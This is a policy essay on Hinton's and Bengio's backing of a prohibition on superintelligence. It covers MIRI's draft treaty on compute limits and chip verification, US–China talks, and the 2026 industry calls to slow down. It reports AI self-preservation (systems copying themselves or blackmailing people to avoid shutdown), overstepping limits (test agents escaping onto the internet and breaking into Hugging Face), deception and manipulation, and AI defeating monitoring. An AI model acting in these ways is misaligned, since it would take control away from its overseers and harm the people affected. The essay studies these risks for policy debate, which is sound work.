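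Shorter timelines help explain the urgency. In the press release, Bengio said that the most advanced AI could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks "within just a few years". He had set out the evidence in 2025 slides for the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system. He relied on measurements by Kwa and colleagues of the length of tasks AI can complete, judged by how long a person would need to do them. That length was doubling about every seven months, and he extrapolated the curve to reach human level within five years. At that rate, an AI that can do a one-hour task now could do a task of about 380 hours in five years, which is more than two months of full-time work. This assumes that the trend will continue, and success on long tasks is not the same as general intelligence. But Bengio also wrote in the slides that nobody knew how to align such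 systems. If that problem takes many years to solve, his concern holds even if the forecast is off by a few years.

Bengio did not use the word "ban" or "prohibition" in the press release or in his own post about signing. In the post he asked for "robust technical guardrails" and a stronger public say. In both texts he treated superintelligence as something people might build once they know how to do it safely. His non-profit, LawZero, was working on guardrails for AI agents, and many of its contributors signed too. If their work succeeded, it would help end the prohibition. Bengio therefore had a professional stake in a policy that makes further progress depend on safety research, though he had been asking governments for bans "until we have clear evidence" of safety since 2023, two years before he founded LawZero.

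### What Hinton said

Hardin quotes about a dozen people in the press release, but not Hinton. Hinton's reasoning is clearer from what he said elsewhere that autumn. On 18 November, four weeks after the launch, Sanders interviewed him before an audience at Georgetown University in Washington. The Hoya covered the event in *Bernie Sanders, Nobel Laureate Warn Against AI Misuse, Potential Threats to Democracy*.

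Hinton repeated his argument that an AI able to set its own subgoals would seek control, and added that it would try to stay in existence. He compared such systems to politicians, who start out wanting to do good and soon realise they need more control to do it. He said some AI systems had already tried to copy themselves to other computers when people were about to turn them off. By then, researchers had seen such behaviour mainly in experiments set up to test for it. As in July, he warned that people could not turn off an AI persuasive enough to talk them out of it.

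If he is right about this, that is a good argument for prohibiting the development of superintelligence instead of regulating its use. Regulators can usually allow a product onto the market and recall it if it causes harm. They could not recall a superintelligence that had persuaded people not to switch it off, so they would have to establish that it was safe before anyone built it, as the first condition for lifting the prohibition requires. In July, though, Hinton had concluded from the same argument that AI must be benevolent. The argument supports both conclusions, because people who cannot control a superintelligence can still refuse to build it or make sure that it is benevolent. Someone who is unsure of success at either may want to try both.

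Within a month of the statement, The Hoya reported that Hinton and Sanders had reaffirmed the "inevitability" of AI. The word is the newspaper's, and Hinton's closest quoted remark was about education. He said that universities should not try to exclude AI, "because that's the future", and compared a student with a chatbot to a person with a pocket calculator. That view is consistent with the statement, which calls for prohibiting superintelligence but praises AI tools in its preamble.

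The prohibition's narrow scope also answers most of Hinton's old objection that stopping AI would mean giving up its benefits. The statement does not address his other objection, that countries would not stop and could not check on each other. He could sign without having changed his mind about that, because a person can want a prohibition without expecting one. Many of the Americans in FLI's poll were in that position. Nearly two-thirds of respondents opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, and 67% expected developers to build it anyway.

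### Russell's reading

Russell saw the statement as a demand for safety measures rather than a ban "in the usual sense". He asked whether such measures were "too much to ask" for a technology that its own developers said had a significant chance of causing human extinction. On this reading, superintelligence would be treated like a new medicine. A company must show that a drug is safe before selling it, and people don't usually consider that requirement a ban on medicine.

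The comparison with medicine is imperfect because drug companies may develop a new drug and test it on volunteers to collect the evidence that regulators want. A company could not build a superintelligence to find out whether it was safe. Nuclear power stations are a closer match, since regulators commonly examine the design before allowing construction. But engineers can predict how a reactor will behave from well-understood physics, and nobody had a comparable theory for superintelligence. A safety requirement that sounds ordinary would therefore have worked as a complete ban in 2025 and for as long as the theory was missing.

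Other signatories called it a ban. Mary-Anne Williams, a professor at the University of New South Wales who has worked in AI for more than three decades, wrote in Asia Times that the statement was a "short, unequivocal call for a global ban" rather than a temporary pause. FLI used the word in the title of its October newsletter, and Tegmark said in the press release that experts wanted to ban superintelligence. Russell was describing what would end the prohibition, while Williams was describing what would happen until then. His description is useful for a reader who fears that the signatories want to stop AI forever, but a company planning to build superintelligence would find hers more accurate.

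### The charge of vagueness

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who had worked in the Trump White House, thought the statement silly and counterproductive. According to TheZvi, Ball argued that any version specific enough to carry out "would not feel nice to sign". He thought that if countries did not coordinate, somebody would build superintelligence as soon as it became possible. If they did coordinate, he feared they would have to create a global organisation with almost unchecked power. In his view, people could sign comfortably only because the text let them avoid choosing between the two. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed with Ball and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

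Scott Alexander, a blogger, replied that people often need to declare a goal before they can work out how to reach it. Once it is common knowledge that many of them care, he argued, they can start to compare plans. He also asked why the plan Ball imagined would be worse than doing nothing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called the statement "basically common sense" and agreed that it was not a detailed policy. Tegmark gave the example of child labour, which people rightly wanted to ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour".

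Ball answered, with some justification, that child labour was far easier to restrict. A legislator can pick an age and argue about it later, and an inspector can check a worker's date of birth. Nobody has a comparable number for superintelligence. Still, the example supports Tegmark's narrower claim that campaigners can call for a rule before they have drafted it. Simeon, another of Ball's critics, pointed out that societies have also banned dangerous technologies without creating an all-powerful authority.

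Ball also objected to the requirement to prove that superintelligence is safe before building it, because he did not see how existing AI research could continue under that rule. He said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had called for never building superintelligence. Kokotajlo was surprised, since he had assumed that FLI included the requirement as a concession to people like Ball. TheZvi doubted that Ball would have stayed silent.

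Ball's worry makes sense if regulators have to judge every step towards superintelligence before a developer takes it. A permanent ban on a distant goal might not affect ordinary research, but a duty to prove safety could apply to each new model that might bring superintelligence closer. TheZvi replied that the loudest critics did not expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own forecasts a reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect AI development over that period. This argument works against Krishnan, who had said that he did not expect even AGI any time soon. It is weaker if regulators are cautious, because they cannot be sure which model will be the last safe one and may start refusing permission early. TheZvi also thought that nobody could ever strictly prove a superintelligence safe, and that the realistic aim was to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.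 FLI asked for consensus rather than proof, so its text allows this, but it leaves others to decide what level is acceptable.

The lack of detail made it possible for some people to sign. TheZvi had refused to sign the pause letter, judging it "deeply flawed", and believed that opponents had since used it to mock anyone who worried about advanced AI. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants a halt to the race for superintelligence, would have written a different text in 2025 but did not want to quarrel over small differences. Hinton, too, had turned down a letter with a threshold and a timetable and then signed a statement without them. His signature is good evidence that he wanted nobody to build superintelligence under the conditions of 2025, but not that he would have accepted any particular treaty, inspector or limit on computing power, because FLI did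 not ask him to.

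## Whether a prohibition on superintelligence could be defined and enforced

Hinton's main objection in 2023 was that countries would not stop developing AI and could not verify one another's promises to stop. FLI did not answer this in the superintelligence statement, but a few weeks later Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried to in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They quoted FLI's demand and described a treaty that would put it into effect. They believed the treaty would work technically if governments adopted it at once, but conceded that governments did not yet have the political will.

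### Drawing a line before superintelligence exists

FLI defined superintelligence by what the finished system could do. Inspectors could not test for this before the system existed, and testing it afterward would be too late. Scher and colleagues therefore proposed limits on what developers need to build superintelligence, mainly computing power and new methods.

The draft treaty in the full version of the report (2025) defines superintelligence as AI so capable that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". But inspectors would not have to apply this definition to a real system, because anyone who exceeds the treaty's limits without permission counts as trying to build superintelligence, whatever they say they are building.

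The main limit is on the number of arithmetic operations that a computer performs while training a model.

| Operations in the training run | Status under the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | Legal without permission |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Legal with approval and monitoring, using only methods on an official list |
| Above 10²⁴ | Illegal |
| Above 10²³, for further training of an existing model | Illegal |

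Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times what these limits would allow. People could keep using it and other existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale. The prohibition would therefore cover models well short of superintelligence. Dean Ball had raised a similar concern when he asked how ordinary AI research could continue under FLI's demand.

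Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they called their numbers guesses that need more study. They argued that governments should not wait for clearer signs of danger, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains models, which requires much more intrusive inspections. The campaigner Andrea Miotti also argued against waiting for "another warning shot" (Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*). In their 2024 *Science* paper, Hinton and Bengio had instead proposed a halt triggered by worrying capabilities, which depends on tests that they described as unreliable.

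The idea of a treaty limiting computing power is older than FLI's statement. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with principles from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The nuclear treaty let five countries keep their weapons while the others promised not to acquire any, whereas the chemical convention bans the weapons for every member. A ban on superintelligence would have to resemble the chemical convention, since the danger does not depend on which country loses control. It would also have to work better than either treaty. Scher and colleagues pointed out that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the nuclear treaty, and they thought that even one superintelligence would be too many.

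Bernie Sanders and the congressman Greg Casar proposed a national law instead of a treaty. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and a system that meets either one would be illegal. The first covers AI that could plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity", which is close to MIRI's definition. The second covers AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is a much lower standard than FLI's, and a court could decide that chatbots already on sale in 2026 met it. The bill would also pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency was running and had set clear rules.

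Legislators writing any workable ban would have to choose how broadly to define superintelligence. A definition as narrow as FLI's would let developers legally come very close to it, but adding a safety margin would also forbid systems that may be harmless and useful. FLI could avoid this choice because it asked people only to endorse a goal.

### Following the chips

Hinton thought it would be almost impossible to verify that nobody was doing AI research in secret. MIRI's plan relies on the fact that training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from very few suppliers.

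The first task is to find the chips that companies and governments already own. Scher and colleagues would have police and intelligence agencies combine sales records, compulsory declarations, electricity use, tips from whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Satellites would help find the largest sites. An essay in Persuasion describes how the Federation of American Scientists used freely available images to map the construction of a large AI data centre in the United Arab Emirates. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns against relying on such searches to find secret data centres, and recommends tracking the chips themselves. A government could hide a data centre by spreading it over several ordinary-looking buildings, but it would still have to obtain the chips.

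Inspectors would also track each new chip from the factory to its owner. This is easier than finding old chips because the American firm Nvidia designs most of the best AI chips, and only a few plants can make them. It will become harder as China builds its own chip industry, since inspectors would then need access to Chinese factories too.

Next, owners would have to move any large group of chips to a monitored site. The draft sets the limit at the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's powerful H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect companies and laboratories but hardly any private individuals.

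The limit is low so that an unmonitored cluster would take years to train an illegal model. One H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second, so sixteen at full speed would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, where training becomes illegal. At half speed, which is more realistic, they would take four years. The resulting model would be no larger than those of 2025. The limit would be much less effective at protecting the lower threshold of 10²² operations, where monitoring is supposed to start, because the same cluster could reach it in one or two weeks.

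Someone trying to cheat might link many small clusters over a network. To address this, the draft counts chips as a single cluster if they work on a task together or are connected by very fast links. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also discusses limits on networking equipment. During a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange data. Chips used only to answer users' questions exchange much less data outside small groups, so slow connections between groups would hinder training while leaving most everyday use possible.

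Finally, inspectors would check what the chips at monitored sites were doing, mainly whether they were running an existing model or training a new one. At first this would require people with physical access to the machines. Scher and colleagues hoped that engineers would later build tamper-resistant monitors into the chips, which would mean fewer inspections. For training runs between the two thresholds, inspectors would also check that the developer used only approved methods. An unfamiliar algorithm would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research.

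These checks are a reasonable answer to Hinton's objection for the largest training runs. Inspectors could probably have found most of those runs in 2025 if governments had let them in.

### Better algorithms, hidden sites and secret servers

Progress in software is harder for the plan to address. Scher and colleagues cited an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. To keep the same level of protection, inspectors would have to go from monitoring groups of sixteen chips to monitoring groups of five after one year, pairs after two years, and single chips after three. Eventually they would have to monitor ordinary home computers. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer design alone reduced the necessary computation by a factor of about seven.

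For this reason the authors would also restrict research on better training methods. They described this as "normally a bad idea" but saw no alternative. They estimated that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, so governments could interview them, encourage whistleblowers and use intelligence services. Countries already restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons. But a nuclear programme needs uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can look for, while a new training method may begin as an idea and a few small experiments.

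Hinton's original objection to a pause, that nobody could detect secret AI research, applies almost unchanged to a prohibition on superintelligence, because a prohibition that lasts for decades depends on detecting such research. FLI's six-month pause did not depend on it, because algorithms improve too little in six months to matter much. Verification is therefore a harder problem for the prohibition Hinton endorsed in 2025 than for the pause he rejected in 2023, even though people had worked out the details of verification much better by 2025.

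Hidden chips are another weakness. Scher and colleagues expected some owners to refuse to declare their chips, and expected China and the United States each to assume that the other was hiding some. The danger depends on the number of hidden chips, not their share of the world's total, so inspectors could find 99% of all chips and still miss enough for a secret project. Scher and colleagues doubted that any government had a large secret AI facility in 2025, but thought this might change as governments came to understand how superintelligence would affect their power.

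Arms control offers a discouraging precedent for agreeing on how many inspections are enough. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) describes how, in early 1963, the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory for a complete nuclear test ban, and the Soviet Union would accept three. They never agreed on a number, and later that year they banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. Underground tests remained legal. An AI treaty that covered only what satellites can see might similarly leave out the most worrying work.

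In July 2025, Hinton objected that countries would refuse to open their servers to inspectors because the inspectors could see everything on them. MIRI's plan does not solve this problem. Its inspectors would start with physical access to the machines, and MIRI listed leaks of sensitive information among the plan's drawbacks. Chips that could report on their use without revealing an owner's secrets would meet much of Hinton's objection, but engineers were still at an early stage of developing them. Even with such chips, a government might refuse to let foreigners near its military computers.

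Two other problems grow with AI's abilities. Since late 2024, developers have improved some models by letting them spend more computation on each answer, which a limit on training does not prevent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also warns that it may be very difficult to design checks that resist a highly capable AI trying to defeat them. A country with such a system could use it to find weaknesses in the monitoring. All these problems are reasons to halt early, and Scher and colleagues admitted that their plan would become less reliable the longer governments waited.

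### Who would enforce it

The draft treaty gives most of the power to the United States and China. They would be the first two members of an Executive Council that sets policy, approves surprise inspections and can overrule the treaty's technical experts. Other powerful countries might join later. Scher and colleagues reasoned that no agreement could work without the United States and China, and that together they could persuade or pressure nearly every other country.

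The council would make its decisions by consensus, which seems to allow either country to block a surprise inspection of its own sites unless another part of the treaty prevents it. Each country would still have its own satellites and spies, and a refusal would look suspicious. But the refused country would then have to decide whether suspicion was reason enough to start building superintelligence again.

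Countries outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips and to the machines that make them. If one tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. They could then use "other means at their disposal" to stop it, which leaves room for sabotage or military force. Yudkowsky was more explicit in 2023, saying that governments should be willing to bomb data centres. Such threats might be enough against a small state. But neither the United States nor China could safely use force against the other, so between those two the treaty depends mostly on each believing it is better off in the treaty than outside it.

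Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next competitor might need a couple of years. A purely national ban is therefore weak, though these estimates are rough. The bill from Sanders and Casar would punish individuals with up to 20 years in prison and companies with a "corporate death penalty", but these penalties would not deter a laboratory in Beijing. As in the earlier example with one American and one Chinese developer, penalizing only one side can leave it worse off. The bill therefore also commits the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls.

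A country can still start with a national ban as a step towards a wider one. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence research institute, proposes that the United Kingdom prohibit superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states. Because the leading American companies would continue their work in California, a British ban would cost less than an American one, but it would also do less to stop superintelligence.

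In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, written for the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence would almost certainly kill its makers along with everyone else, and that leaders who understood this would have no reason to build it. They think critics who expect a country to cheat exaggerate the temptation by imagining leaders who see a 95% chance of great wealth and a 5% chance of killing everyone, a bet that some government might take.

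This argument holds if leaders become nearly certain that superintelligence would cause extinction. However, many experts put the chance at around 10%, according to the MIRI report. At those odds, a government that fears its rival may well prefer to take the risk. Enforcement therefore matters most when the danger is most in doubt, because a treaty whose members disagree about the odds would need inspectors and penalties.

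### Measuring scientific consensus and public support

FLI did not say who would decide when the two lifting conditions had been met. Scher and colleagues suggested more specific signs of scientific readiness. Researchers would have a track record of several years of solving problems in making AI pursue the goals people intend, and they would agree that their methods also work for superintelligence. Governments would have strong controls against misuse, and a single project under worldwide monitoring would build the superintelligence. The track record is the most useful of these signs because other scientists can check it. But it would come from weaker systems, and success with them may not carry over to a superintelligence.

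A survey is the simplest way to measure consensus. The MIRI report cites one from 2023 in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. If governments had agreed to lift the ban once fewer than 5% of researchers gave such an answer, the field would have been very far from that threshold in 2023. But the respondents were judging AI in general, and most had no special knowledge of safety. Before lifting the ban, governments would need an opinion on a particular design from people who had studied it closely.

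A panel could study the design, and Sanders and Casar propose an expert advisory board for their new agency. But whoever appoints a panel can influence its verdict. AI companies employ many of the people best qualified to serve on it and could control what outsiders learn about their models. A government in a hurry could replace members who objected. Safety researchers might have reasons to keep objecting, since they could lose funding and influence when the ban ended. Requiring the panel to publish its evidence and several countries to appoint its members separately would make a false consensus harder to produce, but it would also make it easier for each of those countries to block a genuine one.

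Public support is easier to count but also easier to manipulate. FLI's own poll showed that results depend heavily on how the question is worded. Pollsters could reduce this problem by asking the same question in many countries over several years, with governments setting the required level of support beforehand. A referendum would be more legitimate, but companies with much to gain could spend heavily on the campaign. They might also use AI to persuade voters, which was one of Bengio's main fears when he signed the pause letter.

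The second condition is especially difficult in China, where citizens cannot vote freely on national policy and the state controls the media. A high level of support there might show only what the government wanted, and in practice the Communist Party would probably decide for its citizens. MIRI's list does not include public support. Under its draft treaty, the United States and China would have to agree before changing the rules, so either government could keep the ban in place, however many scientists and citizens wanted to end it. The two could also lift it together against everyone else's wishes.

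Governments could avoid these questions by setting a date instead. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A date is easy to verify, but researchers may not have made superintelligence safe by then. It also gives countries a reason to prepare for a race when the ban ends. The conditions in FLI's statement address the danger more directly, but they would be much harder to administer.

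### Whether China would stop

Hinton told interviewers in 2023 that China would not pause even if the West did. By late 2026 the Chinese and US governments were discussing the dangers of AI with each other, but neither had agreed to halt anything.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about AI's risks and benefits, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The name is misleading, because "super intelligence" was Trump's new term for AI of every kind. Asked about the term, a Chinese spokesperson said only that China respected the American choice of words, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The two presidents also agreed on a channel for discussing serious incidents, which some compared to the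 Cold War hotline, though it was unclear what would count as an incident. A hotline can prevent misunderstandings and may build trust between the officials who use it, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said the next day that they would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but China's record of the meeting gave little detail (jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said both leaders agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Because the understanding concerns who gives the order to attack,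 both countries can honour it fully and still develop more powerful AI.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, published Qing Yuan's (青原) *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on how to meet the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide. It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative publication, according to jacquesthibs. The journal's website repeated the passage eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), which suggests that the editors included it deliberately.

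Much of that passage agrees with Hinton and Bengio's views, but Qing Yuan does not propose a halt. The essay calls for red lines that nobody may cross and for AI that always remains under human control, but also for room in which industry can experiment. Qing Yuan recommends that countries begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. That would be a very slow route to a treaty on superintelligence. Qing Yuan also blames export controls by "individual countries" for destroying trust between the major powers. According to AsiaOne, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips on the day the issue came out.

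Other Chinese statements support Hinton's forecast. In September, Beijing dismissed American warnings about AI destroying humanity as "fearmongering", and The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) argued that Beijing worried more about people using AI to cause social disorder. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, wrote that Beijing saw calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. She also quoted Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, who thought Chinese developers might need to "speed up their pace". The Chinese AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs. The *Qiushi* essay's warning about an intelligence explosion concerns this kind of recursive self-improvement, which MIRI's draft is meant to stop.

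But the American government was no more willing to stop. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Xi risked little by saying this, since a country that is behind can call for restraint and keep working to catch up. Bessent insisted that American laboratories had to keep their lead, but under MIRI's treaty the United States would give it up. China might lose less from such a treaty because its companies have fewer advanced chips, and it may object less to a limit that also binds the Americans than to export controls aimed only at itself. This is speculation, because no American president has offered to stop if China does.

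## How both men responded when AI companies called for a slowdown in 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a leading AI company, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He had not signed the 2023 pause letter and still did not want a pause. Hinton called Amodei's warning sensible. Bengio also wanted a slowdown but did not trust the companies to carry it out, and within a month he was urging their staff to leave.

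### Amodei's plan and its supporters

Amodei gave two reasons. AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, and he thought this recursive self-improvement had made progress "drastically faster" since about the summer. He also pointed to a July incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could hijack computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

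As he described pacing, companies would keep training new models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

The plan begins with those evaluators. Each company would give a team from an organisation such as METR, which tests AI models, ongoing access much like that of its own employees. The team would check whether the company was keeping its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Amodei also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they improve AI. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products,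 so the companies would need government help, including antitrust waivers, as Wood reported. Lastly, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this was possible and they could verify compliance.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's proposal, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) called this a rare display of unity, and *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) also described it as support for a slowdown. Their endorsement shows that they favoured a slower pace, but not that either wanted a pause.

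Amodei still thought a pause in 2023 would have made "little sense", because nobody would have known what to do with the time. He argued that the models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent, so looking for those dangers in them would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models, he wrote, were an "almost endless gold mine" for research into what can go wrong, and an extra year or two of it could greatly reduce the risk. His argument is reasonable for research on AI agents but weaker for the other work that FLI had proposed for the pause. Governments could have started to set up audits and a regulator in 2023 regardless of what the models could do, and in September 2026 Amodei was still asking them to require outside evaluators at every leading company.

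In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build AI safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Hinton had objected to a pause on similar grounds in 2023. Amodei also outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. The speed limits come closest to a prohibition because they would rule out one way of developing AI.

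Karpf agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but asked whether the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that binds everyone can help the leading company, because its rivals will find it harder to catch up. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing need not take away developers' commercial advantage or the United States' lead. That makes the plan easier for Americans to accept but gives China little reason to join.

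### Hinton's radio interview

Hinton discussed the essay on ABC Radio in Australia. According to Wood's report of 14 September, he said most experts now expected AI to exceed human intelligence within a decade. He also said that nobody knows whether people can keep such systems under control, and that it would be foolish to build them until somebody solves that problem.

Hinton's position is stricter than Amodei's. Under Amodei's plan, companies could keep improving AI at a slower rate until it surpassed people, as long as evaluators were satisfied with each model. Hinton thought nobody should build AI that surpasses people before solving the problem of control, which is close to the superintelligence statement's first condition for lifting the prohibition. The two positions lead to much the same advice for the next few models, so Hinton could praise the essay without sharing Amodei's confidence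 that developers can build AI safely.

Hinton's remarks on ABC were about what would be wise or foolish, which is also different from asking governments for a ban. In May 2023 he had thought that stopping might be sensible but that it was naive to expect it to happen. The ABC remarks don't show whether he now thought countries could verify a ban.

Hinton said experts were estimating the risk from instinct rather than evidence. He put it somewhere between well above 1% and well below 99%, and said nobody knew what figure to give. He had seemed more definite a few days earlier. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him as telling the BBC that a 10% risk of human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate". The two remarks are consistent if he meant that 10% was one defensible guess among many. They may also concern slightly different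 risks, because people could lose control of an AI without dying out. The wide range supports his advice to wait, because experts who cannot tell whether the risk is 2% or 90% are far from the broad scientific consensus that would end the prohibition.

When the interviewer asked how a superintelligence could do irreparable harm, Hinton named engineered viruses, mass manipulation, and attacks on banks, electricity and water. But he thought listing the possibilities missed the point, which was to make sure that such a system never wants to harm people. He had taken the same view in July 2025. A slowdown would give researchers more time to find out how to make an AI benevolent. Hinton thought they needed that time because models in safety tests had already threatened to blackmail people who might turn them off, and had learned to deceive.

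### Bengio's appeals to governments and to staff

On 15 September, three days after Amodei published his essay, Bengio told the news agency AFP that there was "a reason that companies are saying this is going too fast", and that people like him had expected it for a long time. He saw AI agents that can get through a company's cybersecurity on their own as the central threat. BNN Bloomberg carried the interview in *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026).

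He also feared that AI would learn to form personal connections with people and persuade them to do things that suit the AI but are bad for everyone else. In March 2023 he had also warned about manipulation, but as his main example of what people might do with AI. In the longer term, he said, AI might not need people to get things done in the physical world, and in the most extreme case it could destroy humanity. He added that even a shutdown of the banking system would be very serious.

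Bengio told AFP that the world needed guardrails similar to the controls on nuclear arms. A week later he asked the UN Security Council for a system of licences for the most advanced AI. Stanciuc (2026) compared this system to the rules for nuclear power in *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI*. In arms control, states agree to limit their weapons and check on one another, whereas in licensing, a national regulator examines the design of a power station and can refuse permission to build it. Governments would probably need both for AI, since a national licence does not bind foreign laboratories.

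Licensing could amount to a prohibition on superintelligence if regulators rejected every application until scientists agreed that the design was safe. But regulators could also approve an application without the scientific consensus or public support that Bengio had asked for in 2025.

On 23 September, Bengio told the UN Security Council that AI agents had recently acted in "unacceptably dangerous ways, against instructions", and had done things that would be crimes if a human did them. He said that companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions", and explain that they are locked in a race. He published the remarks as *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*.

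BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that executives of three leading AI companies briefed the Council the same day. They included Altman and Amodei, whose speeches Bengio later described as "very similar to mine". Among governments, The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that the United States rejected international controls on AI, while China called for shared global governance. FLI welcomed that week's calls for pacing and coordination but wanted "practical solutions", as Aguirre (2026) wrote in *Statement*.

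On 8 October Bengio published his letter to the employees of the leading AI companies. "We need to slow down," he wrote. "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable." Taken literally, the second sentence is stricter than the superintelligence statement, because scientists could broadly agree that a system was safe and still see a tiny chance of disaster. Amodei wrote a month later that people can never reduce risks to precisely zero. Bengio probably did not mean that a one-in-a-billion risk should stop all development, since he was trying to build advanced AI at LawZero. Still, the sentence shows how unwilling he was by then to trade safety for benefits.

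He accused the heads of the companies of talking often about the risk but doing too little about it. In his view, they had given safety research lower priority while relentlessly pursuing recursive self-improvement. Altman had told the Security Council, "We have a choice in front of us." Bengio replied that the executives were not acting as if they believed that.

Bengio also rejected the two arguments for racing that he heard most often: that China must not achieve recursive self-improvement before the United States, and that each American company trusts only itself to use it morally. He answered that neither country, nor any company, was ready to build such AI safely. Like Yudkowsky and Soares's case against racing, this argument will persuade only leaders who believe that no one is ready to build it safely.

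Bengio doubted that sufficient regulation would come in time, even though companies were asking for it. He compared the moment with 1946, when the United States offered to place the atomic bomb under international control. Bernard Baruch told the UN that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", but the plan failed within a year. Bengio blamed the failure on a race that neither side would leave first. That precedent is discouraging for someone who wants arms control for AI, and it may help explain why he addressed this letter to employees instead of governments.

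Bengio wrote that it was time for employees who truly prioritised safety to leave. He quoted Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic and described an atmosphere of "almost resignation" there, in which staff had accepted that the race was happening and tried to do their own part as safely as possible. Bengio conceded that there are real reasons to stay, above all because insiders have far more information and resources than anyone outside. This is a serious problem for his appeal, because if the most cautious employees leave, the company may become more dangerous without slowing down. The appeal makes more sense if enough people leave to slow the work, or if those who leave achieve more elsewhere. Bengio hoped for the latter, and used the appeal to recruit for non-profits such as LawZero, which he wrote lacked "time, and people like you".

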